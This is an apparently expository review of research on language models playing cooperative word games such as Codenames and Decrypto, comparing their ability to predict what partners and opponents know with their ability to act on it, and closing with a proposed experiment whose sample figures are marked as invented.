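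*Communicate to Play* (2024) used simulated players with different cultural backgrounds in live games of Codenames Duet. Giving these players cultural context made their choices more like those of real people, but their partners were also simulated.

People normally learn how a teammate thinks by playing together, and help from a model may interfere with this. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) watched 54 people in ten groups play three rounds of Codenames each, with an AI assistant supporting the clue-givers, and then held focus groups. The assistant helped players think of ideas and narrow them down. But it also made it harder for teammates to build a shared understanding, known as a team mental model, and weakened their social connections. This may be because a clue from an assistant reveals less about how the clue-giver thinks.

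### Learning which partner you have

A Codenames program can adapt to a partner without representing that partner. In *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, Archibald and Brosnahan (2024) built a program that contains seven ready-made players, called experts, most of which use different word embeddings. On each turn, the program lets one expert give the clue or make the guesses, and it gradually comes to favor the experts that do well.

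To judge the results, the program gives each of the 36 possible outcomes of a turn a rating. Finding two of the team's words without a mistake is worth 1.94, and picking the assassin at once is worth −9.74. The program then chooses the expert with the highest value of

average rating + 0.5 × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of turns so far and n is the number that this expert has played. The second term is large for experts that have had few turns, so the program keeps giving them a chance.

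Each team played 50 games in a row. When one of the experts used the same embedding as the partner, the adaptive program did almost as well as that expert. Archibald and Brosnahan then removed the matching expert, which is more like meeting a stranger. As the sender, the program had an average rating of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the single expert that did best across all partners. The ratings are designed to predict wins between two teams, and a difference of 0.23 corresponds to winning about 56% of games. As the guesser, the program did slightly worse than the best single expert. That comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the expert after seeing how it did with every partner.

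Bills, Archibald and Blaylock, in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, presented a Bayesian version at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Their sender holds several candidate models of the guesser, which start out equally likely, and updates their weights after each guess:

P(candidate | guess) ∝ P(guess | candidate) × P(candidate)

Suppose the sender's partner could be one of two types, one who associates "cricket" with the sport and one who associates it with the insect. The sender gives the clue "cricket, 3" for "match", "pitch" and "ball", and the partner picks "grass", a neutral word.

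| Candidate | Weight before | Chance of picking "grass" | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Insect | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 86% |

The new weights affect the next clue. In Bills and colleagues' scoring, each turn subtracts 1 point, each of the team's words adds 1, an opponent's word subtracts 1, and a neutral word adds 0. Picking the assassin subtracts as many points as the team has words. Suppose the sender is considering "bowler, 3" for the same three words. The sport candidate would find all three, for a value of 2. The insect candidate would think of a bowler hat and pick "hat", another neutral word, for a value of −1. The safer clue "lighter, 1" would lead either candidate to "match", for a value of 0.

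With equal weights, "bowler" has an expected value of 0.5 and is the better clue. After the guess of "grass", its value falls to 2/7 − 6/7, or about −0.57, so the sender should give "lighter" instead.

The real program estimates each candidate's guesses by simulation. One version adds random noise to the clue's position in the candidate's embedding, which allows for partners who don't quite match any candidate. The program also starts every count of guesses at 1. Otherwise, one unexpected guess could give every candidate a probability of zero, and the program could learn nothing more.

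Bills and colleagues gave the sender four candidate embeddings and tested it with guessers that used these or four others. Each pair played 500 games without an opposing team. The table's first row uses the best of the four non-adaptive senders for each guesser.

| Sender | Wins with familiar guessers | Wins with unfamiliar guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-adaptive sender | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Bayesian, without noise | 96.0% | 76.1% |
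| Bayesian, with noise | 86.0% | 87.2% |

Two of the unfamiliar guessers used word models similar to the candidates, one a smaller version of GloVe and the other a combination of GloVe and Word2Vec. With the other two guessers, the Bayesian sender with noise still had win rates 18 and 19 percentage points higher than the best non-adaptive sender.

Learning which candidate fits best can't explain all of this gain. A sender that identified the best candidate at once and then played like the matching non-adaptive sender would only equal the first row. The rest must come from choosing better clues, such as ones that still work when the guesser's associations are slightly different. The Bayesian sender can also avoid the assassin in particular, while the non-adaptive senders treat all wrong words alike. Testing a version that never updated its weights would show how much of the gain comes from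 learning about the partner.

The Bayesian approach worked less well for guessers. With unfamiliar senders, the best Bayesian guesser won 53.4% of its games, compared with 70.6% for the best non-adaptive guessers. Bills and colleagues think this is because the guesser has to learn about both the board and the sender from the same clue, and so learns less about either. All the partners were programs using word embeddings, so neither study shows how well an adaptive player would adjust to a person.

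### Whether language models develop habits with one partner

When two people keep describing the same shapes to each other, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such a temporary agreement between two partners a conceptual pact. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs to see whether the model forms these pacts.

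The players saw a board of 20 tangram pieces. In each pair, one player described a target piece and the other had to find it, and they swapped roles after each success. The human pairs succeeded in 99.8% of rounds and the GPT-5 pairs in 95.0%, but they used about 21 and 129 words per round, respectively.

Partners may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because anyone would describe the shape that way. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another in which the players described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. The artificial partners had experience of the game, but not with each other. Among people, real partners shared more wording than artificial ones, and the gap grew over time. Among GPT-5 copies, the overlap was close to the maximum, with no statistically detectable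 difference between real and artificial pairs.

This is strong evidence that shared wording between copies doesn't show adaptation, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't adapt. The researchers ended a session whenever the describer gave away the target's label, so GPT-5 pairs played only 20 rounds on average, compared with 78 for people. With 20 pieces on the board, GPT-5 pairs described each piece about once, which left little chance to shorten a description, while people described each piece almost four times. The GPT-5 copies' wording also overlapped so much from the start that a shared history could hardly have increased the overlap.

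Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used a game with more repetition in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. A sender described each of four everyday objects six times without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guessed the object from each description. As the game went on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open models didn't become more concise, and often used longer descriptions and new words.

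The researchers then trained the two open models on examples from 2,000 television scripts, in which speakers mention something again in fewer words. The training included no clue games, but the effect carried over to them. Gemma's descriptions shrank from 42.1 to 31.0 characters over a game, and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. People's descriptions shrank to 17.3 characters, although that figure excludes the 35.5% of participants whose wording was least consistent. Hua and colleagues believe these participants thought they had to change their descriptions each time.

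A model that has learned to shorten its description on a second mention may do so with any listener, including one who didn't understand the first description. Hua and colleagues note that speakers sometimes need to return to a longer description when a listener is confused, and leave this case for future work.

Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to be both brief and successful, and it has the best results with people. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, listeners responded 52% faster to its descriptions. Listeners also get faster as they learn the pictures, but on the last repetition they responded faster to this model than to one trained only for success. In one game, the model settled on a description of a picture that left out the kites, because another picture had kites too. That description was adapted to the set of pictures and might have helped any listener. Replacing the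 listener halfway through a game would better test whether the model adapts to a particular person. If it does, it should go back to fuller descriptions for the newcomer, then shorten them again.

### Reaching a teammate before a rival

Connections, a spoken word game unrelated to the newspaper puzzle, rewards players for knowing what one person knows and another doesn't. *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) tested three copies of GPT-4o on it. One player, the setter, chooses a secret word and reveals its first letter. A guesser thinks of a word starting with that letter and gives a clue to it. If another guesser names the word and the setter doesn't, the setter must reveal the next letter. If the setter names it, the clue is blocked. The setter can't block a clue to the secret word itself, so the guessers win when one of them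 names it.

In the paper's example, the secret word is "catamaran". The clue "Garfield like?" fails because the setter answers "cat", but "induces a pause in a sentence" works because the other guesser says "comma" and the setter fails to guess it.

As in Dixit, a sender who knows nothing about the other players does best with a clue that each has a 50% chance of understanding. But here the clue works only if the teammate understands it and the setter doesn't, so with one teammate and one setter answering independently, it works only 25% of the time. A sender who knows the others can do much better. If the revealed letter is B and the clue is "sport I played in high school", an old friend might guess "badminton" while the setter guesses "baseball" or "basketball". If the friend has a 90% chance of understanding and the setter 20%, the clue works 72% of the time.

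The GPT-4o players fell far short of this. Over 19 games, they gave 1,575 clues before the winning ones. The setter blocked 46% of these, the other guesser got 47% wrong, and only 7% led to a new letter. In 13 of the games, the guessers needed more than the 50 clues that Parikh and Ghosal suggest as a possible limit.

The main problem was that the setter and the guessers were copies of the same model. The setter blocked 46% of the clues, so an equally good teammate answering independently should have understood about 46% of the rest, but teammates understood only 12%. The copies tended to understand and miss the same clues, so a sender had little difference between them to exploit.

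The scoring also makes wrong guesses hard to interpret, because it counts some clues as misunderstood when they were clear to everyone. In a game with the secret word "xenophobia", one guesser gave a clue for "xylograph". The setter and the other guesser both answered "xylography", and the game recorded a wrong guess. The same thing happened with "xenolithic" and "xenolith".

Parikh and Ghosal report that models gave different clues when the prompt assigned them a profession, age or culture, and could use each other's backgrounds when told about them. They give no figures for either observation, and suspect that models wouldn't discover these differences unaided. They also propose that a player learn about the others by keeping an estimate of what each of them knows, moving it towards a word when that person understands a clue to it and away when they don't. They haven't yet tested this in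 a game.

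## Whether models fail to know what others think or fail to use it

A sender who gives an obvious clue in Decrypto may not have realized that the interceptor would understand it, or may have realized and given it anyway. Lupu and colleagues tried to tell these two mistakes apart by adding questions about the players' beliefs to their games.

### Predicting the interceptor's guess

In a perspective-taking test, the sender gave three clues as usual and then had to predict the interceptor's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, but the interceptor guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns.

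That result is less bad than it looks, because a sender who can name only one guess should name the likeliest. Suppose the sender estimates that the interceptor has a 40% chance of guessing the right code and at most a 15% chance of guessing any other. The sender should then predict the right code, even though the interception is more likely to fail than succeed. A sender who judged the odds perfectly could therefore predict an interception on far more than 52% of turns. Asking senders for a probability would have avoided this problem.

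The models' reasoning on the first turn, when the interceptor can only guess at random, is clearer evidence. In one game the keywords were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", and the code was 1-4-3. Llama considered a few associations, concluded that the guess would probably be random, and predicted 2-3-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly listed the four keywords among the things the interceptor knew, and predicted 1-4-3. OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake.

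Lupu and colleagues then added a reminder to o1's prompt that the interceptor didn't know the keywords. The model's reasoning repeated this but still assumed that the interceptor would think of hill, marriage and material and turn them into 1-4-3 "in some consistent numbering system". Even an interceptor who guessed all three words couldn't know which number went with each.

Llama's predictions were the least accurate, but this is weak evidence of lower ability. A model that always predicts the right code will be correct whenever the interceptor succeeds, which is about half the time. If the interceptor guesses at random, even a model that correctly expects this has only a 1 in 24 chance of predicting the guess.

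Lupu and colleagues see two failures in the other models' answers. The models misjudged what the interceptor knew, and they had given clues that they themselves expected the interceptor to decode. The second failure is harder to prove because the question came after the clues, and a model may never have considered the interceptor's guess while choosing them.

Llama gave better answers without playing better, so understanding that the interceptor lacks the keywords is evidently not enough to produce a good clue.

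### Remembering a mistaken guess

Lupu and colleagues also adapted the unexpected-contents task, the one with sweets in a crayon box. From the second turn on, they asked the interceptor three questions:

- What are the four keywords?
- Now that you have seen the real keywords, what did you think they were before?
- Now that you have seen the real keywords, what would a second interceptor, who hasn't seen them, think they were?

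The second question tests whether the model recognizes a change in its own belief, and the third tests whether it can attribute a false belief to someone else. The researchers counted only turns where the first answer was wrong.

Each test has a weak and a strong version. The model passes the weak version with any answer except the real keywords, but passes the strong version only if it repeats its answer to the first question. Suppose the keywords are "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", and the interceptor first guesses "sun", "music", "storm" and "bird". If it later says it had thought of "fame", "music", "storm" and "bird", it passes the weak version and fails the strong one.

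Most models did well on the weak versions, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. On the strong versions, no model scored above 10%.

The strong versions seem to test self-consistency more than theory of mind. A child who is asked what she thought was in the box can remember her answer. The models got each question separately and couldn't see their earlier answers, so they had to work out from the past clues which words they would have chosen. All four words also had to match, so a model that reproduced each word 56% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 10%.

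The strong version of the third question is even odder, because two interceptors may think differently. Given the past clues "sun" and "fame", one might think of "star" and another of "celebrity". So it may be sensible for a model to predict a list for another interceptor that differs from its own.

Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that success probably requires a consistent representation of the keywords or strong counterfactual reasoning. They turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers where they could, but a reworded question can still get a different answer. Asking the first question twice in different words would be a useful control. If the two lists matched only 12% of the time, a strong score of 10% would be close to the best possible.

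The weak versions are too easy because changing one word is enough to pass. They may also penalize models that guess well. A model that got three keywords right the first time has to remember its single mistake, while a model that got all four wrong can pass with almost any answer. This could explain some of Llama's small lead.

The first-turn transcripts are the best remaining evidence that newer reasoning models did worse than Llama. Lupu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers caused this, because it rewards a model for always giving a definite answer. They haven't tested this, and the newest models in their experiment date from early 2025.

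### Good predictions and bad moves

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the ICML version of the paper that Ahuja and colleagues cite, measure the two abilities separately. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and the error in the predictions measures it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to that particular agent. Its measure is regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best possible response:

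regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward)

Psychologists usually need to test only whether a person can predict a friend's move, because someone who can will normally act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume the same of language models.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response earns 1 point a round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves and calculated the regret of a player who trusted those predictions.

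| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move almost every time but played little better than at random. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. A player can learn that paper keeps winning without considering why, which may explain this result that Riemer and colleagues find puzzling. DeepSeek-R1's success didn't extend to an opponent that responded to its moves, against which its regret rose to 0.906.

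Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.238, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the game from scratch. Stressing in the prompt that the model should maximize its reward reduced its regret to 0.153.

These failures may have little to do with reasoning about what others think. The moves in that test were named with arbitrary letters, so the model had to find the winning reply in a table of payoffs while reading a long record of earlier rounds. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over long contexts. A Codenames sender has no payoff table to consult, and could act on a prediction by discarding a clue that leads to the assassin.

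Riemer and colleagues also describe how their distinction would apply to word games. A Codenames guesser shows literal theory of mind by working out which words the sender means, and functional theory of mind by deciding when to guess them. The guesser may be wise to save a doubtful word for a later turn, because guessing it now could help the other team. In Taboo, a sender may know exactly how strongly this guesser associates one word with another but still search badly for a clue that avoids the forbidden words.

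Their account of Wavelength is less convincing. They treat knowing what a partner associates with a phrase as literal theory of mind, and knowing how the partner uses the scale as part of functional theory of mind. But where the partner would place "early winter" between hot and cold is also a fact about the partner, so a sender who gets it wrong has made a bad prediction. A test of the two abilities in Wavelength should therefore ask the sender what number it expects the partner to guess.

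### Models that need reminding

Using very short stories about everyday life, *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a gap between models' ability to tell what someone knows and their ability to use that information. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The test has 1,147 stories, and guessing would score 50% on each question. Updated results include GPT-5.

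| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The design exaggerates the gap somewhat. The main character never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and a model that habitually says no would score well. The right answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable. A model that is cautious about moldy food will tend to get it wrong, regardless of what it understands about Mary.

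Gu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a follow-up experiment, in which they put the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt before asking what the character would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference. The models already had the information they needed but often didn't use it until the prompt restated it. Restating it wasn't always enough, though. When the question was whether the action was reasonable, it raised Claude's score to 84.1% but GPT-4o's only to 42.2%.

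In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would keep away because helping would risk a snakebite. It attributed its own knowledge of the snake to the neighbor, just as Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed its own knowledge of the keywords to the interceptor. Claude might have answered correctly if Lupu and colleagues had asked whether the interceptor knew the keywords. Its wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence that it didn't understand the rules, and better evidence that it didn't apply them.

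### Stronger results from 2026

Slater and colleagues used the same material to test whether models know what others believe and whether they can use that knowledge. In effect, they reversed the Sally-Anne task, so that the model had to create the false belief. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, the model can send her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move it. Other goals concerned what one character believes about another's belief, and a task could combine up to three goals. The researchers also turned each task into a finished story with questions about who believed what.

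On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act (functional theory of mind) as when it had to answer questions (literal theory of mind). GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It also did better than the 40 human participants when it had to act, although they had passed two simple tasks to qualify.

Every model was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, and so were the people. To create a false belief, a player has to control what the character doesn't see. A Decrypto sender has a similar problem with the interceptor.

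The largest comparison is *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,099 model agents and 251 people played two economic games. In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the player's expectations.

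GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from people's average of about 27. Three other models scored much lower, but they improved when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 points to 27.8, DeepSeek from 18.0 to 25.1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that models can predict others but don't think to do it, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so neither can have improved by foreseeing what the employer would do. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which made it easy to catch. With the step, it worked in about 40% of rounds. Making a prediction may have helped mainly by breaking this habit of near-constant shirking.

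The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three, and it was the only kind of player that did better as the opponents became more sophisticated. But it had the last ten rounds in its prompt and no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction first didn't raise its overall score in this game.

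*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) isolates a separate difficulty, finding out what someone thinks. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts. Learning two of these would persuade it, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to decide what to leave out, as in a game of selective clues.

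In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions. So o3 could use information about another mind but didn't manage to collect it. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, especially when it could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to rhetoric, which works on people but had no effect on the program. Success at influencing people therefore doesn't prove theory of mind either.

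Newer models still make mistakes about who knows what. FANToM (Kim et al., 2023) presents conversations that people join and leave, then asks several questions about what each person knows. On its strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about the same hidden information correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original study, which used a different method of grading.

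In one error, Opus 4.8 assumed that a latecomer knew what the others had said before he arrived. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left out a participant who had heard the information but hadn't explicitly said so. Some of the test's official answers are also doubtful. In one conversation, a speaker greets Nina as Elena, who was there earlier, so a model has some reason to conclude that he thinks Nina heard the story. The test may therefore overstate the gap between models and people.

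### Why a capable model might still give poor clues

GPT-5 can plan around other characters' beliefs better than a group of people, yet three-quarters of its clues in the Dixit tournament were obvious to everyone. A general inability to act on others' beliefs can't explain both results, but three narrower explanations could, and more than one may be true.

Training is one of them. Developers train chat models to be explicit and helpful, and a clue that only one listener understands is neither. A model trained this way might give plain clues even when it knew that opponents would understand them. The literal clues in Dixit and Decrypto fit this explanation, and so does the sharp drop in literal clues when Kommers and colleagues changed the prompt. But that prompt only made clues more ambiguous, which doesn't mean that the right listener would understand them. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5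 to use short analogies, which barely helped its human partners. A proper test would have to compare the same model's clues before and after its training as an assistant.

The second explanation is that models search badly. A sender could predict every listener's response to any clue and still fail to think of a good one. The gains from reweighting Qwen3 32B's Wavelength clues fit this explanation. It would also account for GPT-5's success elsewhere, because those tasks offer fewer choices. A player in the inspection game chooses between two moves, and Slater and colleagues allowed six kinds of action, but a sender can choose from the whole language.

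Models may also fail to know what others think, because beliefs are harder to predict in word games than in Slater and colleagues' tasks. In those tasks, characters believe what they have seen, and a model that knows this rule can work out the rest. No such rule determines how strongly "fusion" will suggest jazz to an interceptor who has seen "saxophone". Models do know a great deal about human associations, since the best of them guess from Wavelength clues about as accurately as people. But a sender, unlike a guesser, knows the target, and the transcripts about the keywords and the snake suggest that models have trouble setting aside what they know. This would make a sender overestimate how clear its clues are to both listeners, so subtle clues would seem no safer than plain ones.

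### An experiment to separate the explanations

A quick first test, suggested by Moore and colleagues' design, would be to show a Decrypto sender the interceptor's current guesses at the keywords. If the sender's clues became harder to intercept, it had been missing that information. If they didn't, the problem must be in how it finds or chooses clues.

A fuller experiment would separately test finding clues, predicting how others will decode them, and choosing among them. Researchers would take positions from real games and collect about 20 sets of clues for each, some from people and some from models. Many teammates and interceptors would then guess from every set, to measure how often only the teammate decodes it. In separate conversations, the sender would write its own clues, choose a set from the list, and estimate the chances that the teammate and the interceptor would decode each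 set. A program would also choose from the list, using only the sender's estimates.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| How the clues were chosen | Chance that only the teammate decodes them |
|---|---|
| The sender writes its own | 0.20 |
| The sender chooses from the list | 0.25 |
| A program chooses, using the sender's estimates | 0.55 |
| A program chooses, using the true chances | 0.60 |

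This sender predicts well, because its estimates lead the program to clues that are nearly the best on the list. But the sender doesn't use those predictions when it chooses a clue itself. If the program had scored only 0.25 with the sender's estimates, the main problem would be poor belief modelling. If the sender had scored 0.55 when choosing from the list but 0.20 with its own clues, the problem would be search.

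To test for a trained preference for plain wording, the researchers could show the sender the true chances next to each set of clues. A sender that still chose the plainest set would be either ignoring the risk of interception or following that preference. The researchers could then show only the numbers. If the sender now chose correctly, the wording must have led it to choose the plain clues before.

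The conversations have to be separate because asking for estimates may change the clues, just as the reminders changed models' answers in SimpleToM. That effect should be tested separately by having the sender make its estimates before writing its clues. The test would need a control in which the sender first predicts something irrelevant, because DeepSeek improved in the inspection game even though its predictions were no better than chance. Some of the guessers should be people, since models may share the sender's associations.
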